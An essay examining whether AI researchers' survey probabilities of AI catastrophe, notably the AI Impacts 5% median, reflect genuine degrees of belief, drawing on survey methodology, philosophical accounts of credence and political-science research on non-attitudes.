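# Do AI researchers' survey probabilities of AI catastrophe reflect what they believe?

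## What the surveys asked and what is in dispute

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading artificial intelligence (AI) conferences how likely advanced AI is to end in disaster for humanity. In every round with published results, the median answer to its main question was 5%. In public debate, people tend to take this to mean that the typical AI researcher believes there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity or do something comparably bad. People informally call such a number someone's "p(doom)".

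The 5% figure shows only what answers a few thousand researchers gave on a survey, not whether they believed those answers. The difference matters to anyone who cites the figure as evidence that the people who build AI are worried about it.

### The survey behind the 5%

The figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), led by Katja Grace, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, the largest with published results. In October 2023 the team emailed every researcher they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six major venues. Of 20,066 email addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The team offered each respondent $50 and estimates that the median respondent took 16 minutes to complete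 the survey.

In those minutes, respondents estimated when AI would manage each of four specific tasks, giving three pairs of years and probabilities per task, and gave at least one more set of dates for machines outperforming humans at all tasks. With the questions on consequences, they had to give about twenty numbers, besides answering multiple-choice items, so they averaged less than a minute per number. Someone who already had a view could write it down in seconds, so a quick answer was not necessarily thoughtless, but hardly anyone can have worked out a view on human extinction while filling in the form.

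Every respondent got one question about the long run, which asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. AI Impacts defines this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five kinds of impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the medians, from best outcome to worst, as 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. They do not add up to 100% because each is the middle answer for its own outcome. The long-run question was the only one respondents could not skip, so a researcher with no opinion had to enter numbers or abandon the survey.

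At the end of the survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, gives the wording. The general version asks for the probability that advances in AI will end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version names the cause as human inability to control advanced AI systems, and a third adds a time limit of 100 years. None of the three is conditional on high-level machine intelligence being developed.

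The phrase about disempowerment makes the question broader than extinction and rather vague. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability falls on literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in about other kinds of disaster, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. So "a 5% chance of extinction" is more specific than what the respondents said.

These are the medians that AI Impacts has published for the four questions:

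| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, general version | – | 5% | 5% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | – | 10% | 10% |
| The same, within 100 years | – | – | 5% |

The medians are steady, but individual answers vary widely, so a 5% median does not represent the view of a typical researcher. On the five-outcome question in 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to the extremely bad outcome, and 38% gave at least 10%. Nearly two thirds put some probability on both the best and the worst outcome.

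A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues used the same five outcomes and got a lower number. Grace and colleagues report that, of 2,652 researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, 524 took part, and their median for "extremely bad" was 2%. That is only three percentage points below 5%, but 5% is two and a half times as high, and nothing in the two designs obviously explains the difference.

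The table has no column for the 2024 round, whose results do not appear to have been released. When AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked an online forum for newer data, Grace answered that the 2024 results should be out soon. Three months later, her FAQ still described them as coming. A chart that the commentator Richard Hanania presents as a survey from December 2024, with a median of 10% and a middle half of answers between 1% and 25%, probably shows 2023 data rather than the missing round. Its median is exactly the 2023 median for the question about losing control, and that same month Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published a new analysis of the ESPAI data from 2016, 2022 and 2023. The newest numbers therefore most likely still describe what researchers wrote in October 2023.

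### The quarrel over what the numbers mean

Grace and her co-authors describe the survey answers somewhat inconsistently. Their journal article reports "widespread assignment of credence to extremely bad outcomes from AI", using the philosophers' term for degree of belief. In the FAQ, Grace mostly calls the answers guesses and advises readers to treat them as rough estimates. She adds that even imprecise answers matter because they refute something people used to say, that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. But they refute it only if they reflect some worry, or at least some real uncertainty.

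Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, treated the answers as beliefs. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In the 2022 round, 48% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more. He found the field's calm hard to reconcile with that figure and looked for habits of mind that might explain it. One was calling a forecast "conservative" merely because it sounds normal. In the discussion below the post, he asked people to take their own probabilities seriously when those are around one in ten.

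One commenter there found it hard to imagine someone working through the question, arriving at 10% and concluding that all is fine. The commenter suggested that such people may distinguish only about three levels of probability, so their 10% means little more than "less than half". On this view, the researcher has a belief, but it is much less precise than the figure.

A pseudonymous writer, Violet Hour, went much further in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Bensinger had also posted the essay. Writing no later than early May 2023, Violet Hour doubted that most machine-learning researchers have "any kind of mental state that's well-represented by a subjective probability" of an AI catastrophe. In this view, researchers will give a number if a survey asks for one, but the number does not represent their own belief in any interesting sense.

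Violet Hour argues that many researchers distrust abstract theoretical arguments without direct empirical data. Violet Hour calls this a conservative epistemology and distinguishes it from a fear of sounding extreme, because these researchers doubt that such arguments are evidence at all. The case for extinction from AI relies heavily on such arguments, so on this account the researchers dismiss the hypothesis before considering how likely it is. In Violet Hour's terms, literal extinction is not in their *outcome space*, the set of possible outcomes that a person takes into account when reasoning about a question. On this view, a survey answer is poor evidence that a researcher consistently takes extinction into account, because anyone can produce a number on request.

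Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many officials and epidemiologists did not recommend masks because, they said, evidence for them was lacking. Violet Hour thinks they still considered it possible that masks helped, so one can fairly call their decisions too cautious given what they believed. On this view, many AI researchers have no comparable belief about extinction from AI, so their calm, which puzzles Bensinger, does not conflict with what they believe.

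Violet Hour offers this as an impression of how researchers think and gives no data for it. The weakest step is from "these arguments carry no weight" to "no probability at all". A person who gives an argument no weight can still have a very low credence in its conclusion, and would then presumably write 0% or 1%. Grace makes a related point in the FAQ, in response to the suggestion that 5% is a clumsy way of expressing a minute probability. Grace argues that it is hard to see how anyone whose real guess is one in a million would get to 5%. That objection is weaker if respondents have no credence at all, because the question itself could prompt a number. It asks them to divide 100% among five outcomes and names human extinction as an example of one. Respondents therefore have to consider extinction while answering, and a small round number is a natural answer.

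Violet Hour's reply also contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. A researcher might have read a lot about extinction from AI, and so have the possibility firmly in mind, but still have no idea how likely it is.

### Accuracy and non-response

Two other complaints about the 5% are often confused with this one. The first is that the numbers are bad forecasts. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues this about extinction forecasts in general, and Grace and colleagues themselves warn that their respondents are experts in AI rather than in forecasting, and that there is no established method for making such judgments well. But the accuracy of a number doesn't show whether the respondent believed it. People can sincerely believe things that are very wrong, and hasty guesses from a large crowd sometimes average out near the truth.

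The other complaint is about non-response bias. If worried researchers are more likely to take the survey, the 5% overstates the field's concern. Violet Hour and readers of Bensinger's post raised this, and Bensinger changed his wording so that the 48% no longer seemed to describe researchers at large. The complaint is reasonable, since 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not respond. But it is about who responded, not whether they believed their answers, and respondents in a representative sample could still give probabilities they don't believe.

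AI Impacts has tried to limit and measure non-response bias. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit on reaching the extinction questions. Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average. Most of the traits that Grace and colleagues checked had little connection with the answers, which limits how far differences in the make-up of the sample could have moved the median, but the comparisons cannot show what non-respondents think.

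The enthusiasm of worried researchers for taking the survey does not explain the median answer of 5% on the extinction questions. The best evidence is a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said "a great deal", and those who chose "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5% median as everyone else. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey to make a point about it.

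This is a persuasive defence of the sample, but it is a problem for the claim that the 5% is a belief. The form gave "I can't remember thinking about this" as an example of "very little" thought, and described "a little" as the topic having come up in conversation a few times. People in that position cannot have been reporting a view they had worked out earlier, yet their median was still 5%. Respondents who had thought about the matter a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Either careful thought happens to produce about the same answer as none, or something else produces much of the 5%.

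### Three readings of a 5%

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Someone who is as confident of rain tomorrow as of heads on a fair coin has a credence of 0.5 in rain. A *stated probability* is the number a respondent writes on a form, whether or not it reflects a credence. The dispute is about how respondents' stated probabilities of AI catastrophe relate to their credences, and there are three main possibilities.

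A computer vision researcher who writes 5% may have a *considered credence*, a probability that she held before the survey, has reasons for and would stand by on reflection. She might have read the arguments some years ago, doubted two of the steps, and since thought of the risk as small but real. Saying that researchers "believe" there is a 5% chance implies that they hold this kind of credence.

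Or the researcher may have had no number in mind until she was asked. She remembers a headline and a colleague's remark, feels that 0% would be arrogant and 20% hysterical, and settles on 5%. This is a *constructed answer*, one she puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. It can be sincere, and it may even count as her credence at that moment. But it depends on what the question happened to bring to mind, and she might have answered differently on another day.

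The remaining possibility, raised by Violet Hour, is that the respondent has no credence in the matter and gave 5% only to fill in the box. She could say whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than drawing an ace from a shuffled pack, but her answer would not correspond to anything in how she thinks or plans. Survey researchers use the term *non-attitude* for an opinion reported by someone who has none.

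Each of these interpretations describes one person's answer, and different ones may well apply to different respondents. A median of 5% could come from a few hundred people who held a considered belief about the probability and a couple of thousand who did not, and readers could not tell this from the median alone.

Four kinds of evidence can help distinguish the readings. One is consistency across wordings. Someone with a considered belief about the risk should give much the same number when only the phrasing changes, and should never rate a catastrophe within 100 years as more likely than the same catastrophe at any time. AI Impacts gives different wordings to different people, so comparing the versions of the extinction question shows only how groups answer. But each respondent also answered the five-outcome question, which allows a rougher check on individuals.

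The reasons respondents give are also evidence of whether they believe their answers. Someone with a considered credence can usually explain what drives it and what would change it, whereas someone who just filled in a box may have nothing to add, or may say the number was a guess. Fluent reasons are weaker evidence than they seem, because people are good at justifying an answer they have just given.

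Testing whether a researcher's estimate is stable requires asking the same person twice. A considered estimate should stay about the same over a few weeks without news and change in response to a good argument. The constant 5% median from 2016 to 2023 doesn't show that individuals' estimates are stable, because AI Impacts drew a fresh sample each time, and the median would be just as constant if people gave 5% by default.

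Finally, a belief should affect some of what a person does, such as which research topics they choose. This is the test Bensinger had in mind. It is hard to apply to an individual, who may believe in the danger but see nothing useful to do about it.

Failing such tests is evidence against a considered credence, but it does not by itself distinguish a constructed answer from no credence at all. The pattern of failures can help distinguish them. People construct answers from things like a general trust in technology or a half-remembered argument, so a constructed answer should be consistent with the person's other attitudes even if it varies with the wording. If the person has no credence, the number should depend almost entirely on the format of the question.

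## What it takes to have a degree of belief

Whether a researcher who writes 5% has a credence of 5% depends partly on what a credence is, which philosophers have debated for a century. Their accounts mostly agree about coins and tomorrow's weather but disagree about human extinction, where nobody could collect on a bet, few people make plans and there are no past cases to count.

### Credence as a price

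The best-known account ties belief to betting. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described the degree of a belief as, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and treated a person's credence, or degree of belief, as nothing more than the odds at which she would bet. Elizabeth Jackson gives the modern version in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*. If a ticket pays one unit of value when a claim is true and nothing when it is false, your credence in the claim is the price, in the same units, at which you would be willing either to buy or to sell the ticket. For example, if your price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow is 80 cents, your credence in rain is 0.8.

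Treating degrees of belief as betting prices lets an outsider measure them. It also explains why they ought to follow the laws of probability. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, will lose 20 cents whatever the weather. De Finetti showed that only prices that obey the laws of probability prevent guaranteed losses of this kind.

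But the prices at which people will bet can differ from their beliefs, because some people dislike risk or disapprove of gambling. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), imagined a Zen monk who believes that the mountain opposite him is Everest and not K2, but has no preference among outcomes. He has credences, but no bet would reveal them. Offering a bet can also disturb the credence it is meant to measure. A runner who has bet on her own victory may run harder, so the price she accepts shows how likely she thinks she would be to win if she made the bet. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, regard this difficulty as fundamental.

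Betting prices can't measure a person's credence in extinction. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AI wipes out humanity. The ticket is worthless to its holder whatever she believes, because nobody will be alive to collect. She should also be happy to sell such tickets at any price, since she will never have to pay out. If credence is the price at which a person would buy or sell, then everyone's credence in extinction is zero, even that of someone who is sure it will happen next year. The survey wording also covers permanent disempowerment, which leaves people alive to collect, but nobody knows what $100 would buy them.

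People who want to bet on extinction anyway reverse the order of payment. Someone who is not worried (A) pays someone who is (B) a sum today. If people survive the next ten years, B then pays A $100. If they don't, B has already had a chance to use the money.

Suppose A pays B today for a promise of $100 in ten years. At 4% interest, a certain $100 in ten years is worth 100/1.04¹⁰ today, or $67.56. A sees no danger of extinction and values the promise at that amount. B has a credence of 5% that extinction within the decade will leave nobody to pay or be paid, so B values the promise at 95% of $67.56, or $64.18. Both gain at any price between the two, such as $66.

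The whole effect of B's belief on the price is $3.38. A slightly higher interest rate has almost the same effect, as these prices for B's promise show:

| Interest rate | Chance of extinction within ten years | Value today of $100 if people survive |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | $67.56 |
| 4% | about 0.5% | $67.21 |
| 4% | 5% | $64.18 |
| 4.5% | 0 | $64.39 |

If B accepts $64.39, an observer can't tell whether B fears extinction or just needs cash slightly more urgently than most people. The interest rates people will pay to have money early differ by far more than half a percentage point, so the price is very weak evidence of B's belief.

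The table makes the method look better than it is. None of the survey questions was about the next ten years. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction within a century, spread evenly, puts the chance in the first decade at only about 0.5%, so her belief changes the price by 35 cents. B must also spend the money before the catastrophe to get anything out of the bet. If B puts $66 in the bank at 4%, it grows to $97.70. B then has to find another $2.30 if people survive, and has gained nothing if they don't.

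So the betting account does not make sense of a researcher's 5%. As a definition of credence, it implies that hers is zero, and as a measure of a credence she has independently of betting, it is too crude.

### Credence as what explains a person's choices

Ramsey thought money bets were a crude way to measure belief, and he proposed a more general method. Suppose that, on her own scale of value, someone rates staying at home at 8, a picnic in sunshine at 10 and a picnic in the rain at 0. If she is indifferent between staying at home and going on the picnic, her credence in sunshine must be 0.8, because that is the only credence at which the picnic is worth 8 on average. In general, if she is indifferent between an outcome worth *a* for certain and a gamble worth *b* if a claim is true and *c* if it is false, her credence in the claim is (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*).

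Later theorists turned this into *representation theorems*, proving that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses exactly as if she had numerical probabilities and values and always took the option with the highest average value. One such condition is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. On such accounts, a person's credences are whatever probabilities make the best sense of her choices taken together, whether or not she ever thinks of a number.

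The theorems apply only to people who are fairly consistent, and people often are not. People's choices can also misrepresent their beliefs. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, whom Jackson cites, point out that many people would rather leave the room than brush a cockroach off their desk, even though they know it is harmless. Ramsey conceded that psychologists had abandoned the theory behind his method, but he still thought it a useful approximation, particularly for "our self-conscious or professional life", which would include a scientist's choice of what to work on. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he stopped presenting the theory as psychology and treated the laws of probability as a condition of consistency in acting for the best.

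Extinction adds its own problem, because most choices about it show only the probability multiplied by how much the person minds. Suppose a safety programme would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. One researcher puts that chance at 5% and the loss at 100 units, so the programme is worth 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5 units to her. Her colleague puts the chance at 0.5% and the loss at 1,000 units because he cares more about future generations, so the programme is also worth 0.5 units to him. They will give up the same amount of time and money for it, and an observer could not tell their credences apart.

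A researcher's choice between two ways of preventing the same loss can be evidence of her degree of belief. Suppose she can remove either all risk of extinction from AI or a 1% risk of extinction from an asteroid. If extinction is equally bad in both cases, her choice shows whether she thinks the risk from AI is above or below 1%. But few people face such a choice, and if it is hypothetical, her answer is only something she says, as it is in a survey.

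On this account, a researcher's survey answer of 5% is one small piece of behaviour among many. If everything else she does makes most sense if she assigns a probability of one in a million, that is her credence, even if she wrote 5% in good faith. Bensinger's surprise at how calm the field is fits this account, though people can also act calmly because they care little about the far future.

### Credence as a basic notion

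Eriksson and Hájek concluded from the failure of such definitions that credence is a basic notion. We can't define it in terms of bets or preferences, but we can understand it through its connections with other things. Evidence raises and lowers credences. Credences lead to action when combined with desires, which the monk lacks. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair will normally have a credence of 0.5 in heads.

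Jackson notes that Hájek has since given up this view, though many epistemologists have moved towards a similar one. They treat credence as the familiar state of being more or less confident, and allow that in real people it can be vague, inconsistent and irrational. Jackson says few philosophers deny that people have credences in this broad sense.

On this account, the researcher's 5% can simply report how confident she is, and neither her refusal to bet nor her choice of career refutes it. This account is the most favorable to the survey, but it also offers the fewest ways to check the answers. Jackson proposes asking people who have stated a level of confidence whether they found it by introspection or formed it in response to the question. She adds that a credence that is hard to find by introspection may look the same as no credence.

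Even if a researcher's answers to Jackson's question were reliable, they would not show whether her credence was a considered one. On this account, a level of confidence she formed while reading the survey is already a credence, but not yet a considered one.

### Holton's case against credences

In *Intention as a Model for Belief*, the philosopher Richard Holton (2014) doubts that people have credences in the usual sense. He thinks people form beliefs much as they form intentions. They can't keep every option open, so they settle on a plan and arrange other things around it. In the same way, they settle a question, stop thinking about it and reason from the answer. To keep numerical credences instead, a person would have to store and update an enormous amount of information. A full set of probabilities for just twenty yes-or-no questions would cover 2²⁰ possible combinations of answers,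 more than a million.

Holton draws on an experiment by Barbara Malt, Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy. One group read a story in which a character glimpses an animal that is probably a dog, then estimated how likely the animal was to chew slippers. Their estimates did not differ significantly from those of people who read that the animal was a dog. The first group remembered that the animal was only probably a dog, but reasoned as if it certainly were one.

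Holton also distinguishes believing something to a degree from believing something about a probability. Someone might believe *to degree 0.05* that AI will cause extinction, in which case the probability is part of her attitude. Or she might believe *that there is a 5% chance* of it, in which case the probability is part of the content of an ordinary all-or-nothing belief. Holton thinks that explicit thoughts about probability are all of the second kind. English fits his view, since people say "I believe there's a 50% chance of rain" and not "I believe to the 50% level that it will rain", though he does not put much weight on this evidence.

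Holton's main evidence is a problem that gives the proportion of women who have breast cancer (1%), the chance that a scan detects it (80%) and the chance of a false alarm, and then asks how likely a woman with a positive scan is to have cancer. Fewer than one in ten experienced physicians got it right. When the problem instead described 1,000 women, of whom 10 have cancer and 8 of those 10 test positive, about half got it right. Holton argues that if people reasoned with degrees of belief, the first version should be easier, because it states the degrees they need. The second was easier, which suggests that people are doing arithmetic on statements about probability.

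Holton does allow for doubt. Suppose you believe that Brutus is honourable, then hear rumours that he isn't. You still believe it, but you stop confiding in him. Holton says that in such cases people treat both possibilities as *live*, meaning that they take both into account when reasoning and planning. He calls this partial belief, and it need not involve numbers or even a view on which possibility is more likely.

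People can also give a probability to a possibility that they don't treat as live. Holton gives a non-zero probability to a rogue meteor causing destruction tomorrow, but he makes no plans around it. He thinks imaginary bets are misleading here because a person only has to name a figure, and in such undemanding conditions people may form attitudes rather like credences that they do not otherwise have.

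Answering a survey question takes just as little. On Holton's view, a researcher could write 5%, sincerely believe that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, and still never use that belief in deciding what to do. A reader could correctly say that she "believes there's a 5% chance", but would be wrong to expect her to act on it.

### Replies to Holton

Brian Weatherson gives the fullest answer in *Games, Beliefs and Credences*. He accepts that in explicit thoughts such as "Richard III probably murdered his nephews", the probability is part of the content. He argues that someone can think Richard *probably probably* did it, which is easier to make sense of if "probably" is part of what she thinks than if it describes how she thinks it. But he finds such thoughts odd as beliefs, because it is unclear what would make them true. If "there is a 5% chance" means "there is a 5% chance on the evidence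 I have now", then two researchers who write 5% and 20% need not disagree, because each is describing her own evidence.

Weatherson's main point is that something graded must explain why people act differently as their doubts grow. He proposes that it is being *more confident* in one thing than in another. People often make such comparisons in ordinary speech, and the comparisons don't produce the reasoning errors that Holton relies on. They can be turned into numbers by a method that Weatherson takes from a remark of Ramsey's. Someone has a credence of 5% in extinction from AI if they are exactly as confident of it as of drawing ball number 7 from a barrel of twenty numbered balls. This method involves no prize, so unlike betting, it works for extinction. People can rarely make all the comparisons needed to fix one number, but the ones they can make will fix a range.

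He also thinks that such a graded state helps explain when people reopen a question. In his example, a parent says a salad has no nuts, then learns that it may go into a lunchbox for a nursery where a child might have a nut allergy, and says "I better check". She has no new evidence about the salad. She was fairly confident all along, which was enough when the salad was for her own lunch. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher who never thinks about extinction while training a model might still have doubts that show when someone asks her to approve a dangerous experiment.

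The dog experiment is also weaker evidence than it first looks. The readers remembered that the animal was only probably a dog, but they failed to use that uncertainty. Jackson describes Jonathan Weisberg's explanation that people have both kinds of state and switch between treating a claim as true and treating it as probable. When physicians get a calculation wrong, it shows that they are bad at calculating with figures on a page, but it is little evidence of how confident they themselves are of anything.

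Other philosophers accept that people have degrees of confidence but explain them differently. Carruthers, in *Belief and Knowledge*, suggests that supposed credences are beliefs that contain a rough, non-numerical sense of how likely something is, of the kind that experiments have found in almost every animal species studied. *Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences* (2025) instead treats confidence as a feeling that accompanies thinking. Ramsey had already objected to accounts of that sort, because the things people are surest of, and take for granted, come with hardly any feeling at all. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025) lists objections to putting probability in the content of beliefs, including that small children and animals seem to have degrees of confidence without any concept of probability.

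Holton argues convincingly against precise numerical degrees of belief, and that people seldom use the probabilities they would state, but he does not show that people have no degrees of confidence. The replies to him, however, support the survey less than they may seem to. They show that people are confident to varying degrees about salads, rumours and Richard III, subjects on which they have some evidence. A given researcher may still have no degree of confidence about extinction.

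### Four ways to have no credence

People who deny that a researcher "has a credence" in extinction from AI may mean four quite different things.

**A researcher's credence may be imprecise.** Anna Mahtani uses claims about particular days in London to illustrate how a credence might be a range, such as 0.1 to 0.4, instead of a point. On a more careful account, a person's state of belief is a set of probability assignments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that a range summarizes this set and leaves information out. For instance, a researcher's ranges for extinction from AI and from an engineered pandemic might overlap even though she is sure that AI is the more likely cause, because every assignment in her set gives it the higher probability.

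Some philosophers think that evidence can require imprecise degrees of belief. Adam Elga describes their case in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010) before attacking it. A stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems silly. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise credences, argues that when evidence is this unspecific, we should not assign a precise probability. More brainpower would not help, since the evidence doesn't support one. The arguments about extinction from AI look like evidence of this kind.

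Elga thinks that a perfectly rational person would still have an exact credence. He imagines offering someone two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it can't be sensible to refuse both. A person with an exact credence never will, because A is worth taking if her credence is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But someone whose credence is a range from 10% to 80% has no clear reason to take either bet. If the natural rule allows her to take or refuse each one, she may refuse both.

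Elga considers telling someone whose degree of belief in a claim H is a range to bet according to its midpoint, 45%. She would then have to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, which is as suspiciously precise as the single credence she was trying to avoid.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele reply that Elga assumes too much about what rationality demands, and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. In *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), Sarah Moss argues that choices made at different times support the imprecise view. On her account, a person with an imprecise credence has to identify with one exact value within it when she makes a decision, and may identify with another later.

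The dispute is about whether refusing both bets is always irrational, and Elga says he has no further argument that it is. The answer matters little for the survey, because Elga's conclusion is about perfectly rational agents. If he is right, a researcher with a vague opinion is not perfectly rational, but her opinion is still vague.

**A respondent may have suspended judgment.** She may have read the arguments for and against, decided that they don't settle the matter and taken no side. The philosopher Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgment is an attitude in its own right towards a question one has considered, so someone who has never thought about the question has not suspended judgment on it.

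Friedman also argues, in "Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief" (2013), that suspending judgment is not the same as having a middling credence. Someone who knows nothing about ten unrelated claims may reasonably suspend judgment on each, and also on whether all ten are true. But if each claim has a probability of one half, the probability that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024. So suspended judgment can go with a very low probability and, by similar reasoning, with a very high one.

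Suspending judgment is also different from having the widest possible range of credences, from 0 to 1. Evidence changes a credence by multiplying its odds, and multiplying a range of odds that runs from zero to infinity leaves the range unchanged. A person with that range could never learn anything about the question, whereas someone who has suspended judgment can find a new argument persuasive. If a researcher who has suspended judgment has to enter a number, she may well enter one that she doesn't accept.

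**A researcher may never have considered the outcome.** If she has never thought of extinction as a possibility, she has no credence in it, which is different from a credence of zero. Ordinary updating multiplies the credence she already has, so it can never raise a credence of zero. But she can give 5% to an outcome she had not thought of as soon as someone mentions it. So the survey question could create a credence that she reports accurately a few seconds later.

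**She may have ruled it out without giving it a number.** This researcher has heard of extinction from AI and dismissed it, much as Holton leaves the meteor out of his plans. The forum claim that researchers have no such probability fits her best. She need not consider the outcome impossible or put its probability below some fixed limit. Holton points out that a fixed limit wouldn't work. Someone who ignored every risk under 5% could ignore 4% risks from AI, nuclear war and a pandemic, which together make about 12%. What people dismiss depends on habit, on the effort of thinking about it and on what those around them take seriously. If she has to give a probability in a survey, her earlier dismissal gives her no basis for choosing between 0.01% and 5%.

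A researcher in any of these four positions can write 5%. If her credence is imprecise, the figure partly reflects her opinion. If she has suspended judgment, that is a considered view, and the figure misstates it. If she had never thought about extinction, her answer can be sincere, but she formed it only when asked. If she had ruled extinction out, 5% may greatly overstate how seriously she takes it.

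### One figure from a wide range

Suppose a researcher has thought about extinction from AI for several years and is sure that its probability is between 0.1% and 20%. She has no settled opinion within those limits, so her credence is the whole range, but she has to give a single figure on a survey.

The ordinary midpoint of her range, 0.1% to 20%, is just over 10%. Because the top of the range is 200 times the bottom, she might prefer the geometric mean, which is the square root of 0.001 × 0.2, or about 1.4%. Neither figure represents her opinion better than the other, and most people would use neither method. They would pick a round number that felt about right, such as 5%. She might write 1% on a day when a colleague had mocked the idea of AI catastrophe and 10% after reading a worrying paper, though her opinion had not changed.

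Her 5% isn't false, and it rules out both a one-in-a-million danger and the view that doom is more likely than not. But someone whose credence lies between 4% and 6% could give the same answer on the form. The two should react very differently to someone who argues for 15%, because the second person would have to change her mind to accept that figure, whereas the first already allows for it.

Inconsistent answers are therefore weaker evidence against a credence than they may seem. If a researcher answered 2% in March and 8% in June, that would rule out an exact credence but not an imprecise one. An answer of 60%, or of one in a million if she meant it literally, would count against both unless something had changed her mind.

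### What would show that a credence is present

On the betting account, the evidence for someone's degree of belief has to be what they will pay for a bet. For extinction, that leaves reverse bets, whose prices are hard to interpret, and perhaps the effort people put into finding out. Ramsey describes a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one of the roads is probably right and sees someone half a mile away across the fields whom he could ask. The less sure he is, the further he will walk to ask. A researcher can similarly spend a month studying whether the arguments for catastrophe hold up. She can use what she learns while she is alive, whereas she could not use the winnings from a bet on extinction. But her month of study is evidence of doubt only if the answer could change something she does, and she might be studying because she enjoys the subject.

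Someone who thinks a researcher's degrees of belief are whatever explains her choices would look at her conduct over years and give her survey answer little weight. Her most informative choices would be between reducing one cause of extinction and reducing another, because these depend least on how much she cares about the future.

If credence is just confidence, a researcher's sincere report of a probability is evidence of her credence, and so is the way that report changes as she learns other things. If she comes to think that advanced AI is much harder to control than she had assumed, she should raise her figure or be able to say why not. Occasional incoherence in her figures would not be evidence that she lacks a credence, since on this view credences can be incoherent.

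Holton would ask whether a researcher ever treats extinction as a live possibility in her planning, for instance when she decides which projects to join. If she used "there's about a 5% chance" as a premise in her own reasoning when nobody had asked for a number, he would accept it as one of her beliefs, but not as a credence.

Weatherson's comparisons suggest the most practical test. An interviewer could ask whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than drawing the one marked ball from a barrel of 1,000, then a barrel of 50, then a barrel of four, and repeat the questions a few weeks later. The researcher with the wide range would say "more likely" to the first and "less likely" to the last both times, but would hesitate or change her answer about the barrel of 50. Someone with an exact credence of 5% would answer all three easily. If an interviewee's answers changed between interviews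 even for the barrels of 1,000 and four, although she had learned nothing new, it would be hard to say what she was reporting when she said 5%.

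## How people answer survey questions they have not thought about

Political scientists and economists have long studied what survey answers mean when respondents have barely considered the question. Most of their evidence comes from asking people the same question twice, or from asking them how they arrived at an answer right after they give it.

### Answers that move at random

The political scientist Philip Converse's classic 1964 study, "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics", used interviews that put the same policy questions to the same sample of Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews, although the totals hardly changed. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse guessed that eighteen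 in twenty members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

Converse found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as accurately as their 1958 answers did. If people had simply changed their minds between surveys, answers given four years apart should have resembled each other less than answers given two years apart.

The only plausible explanation he could find for this pattern was that some people have a fixed view and everyone else answers at random each time. Suppose a share *s* of the public has a fixed view. All of them take the same side twice, and so do half of the others by chance, so the share of matching answers is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. If 65% match, *s* is 30%. The time between interviews doesn't affect this share, which is why answers matched as often after four years as after two. The totals stay stable because random switches in opposite directions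 cancel out.

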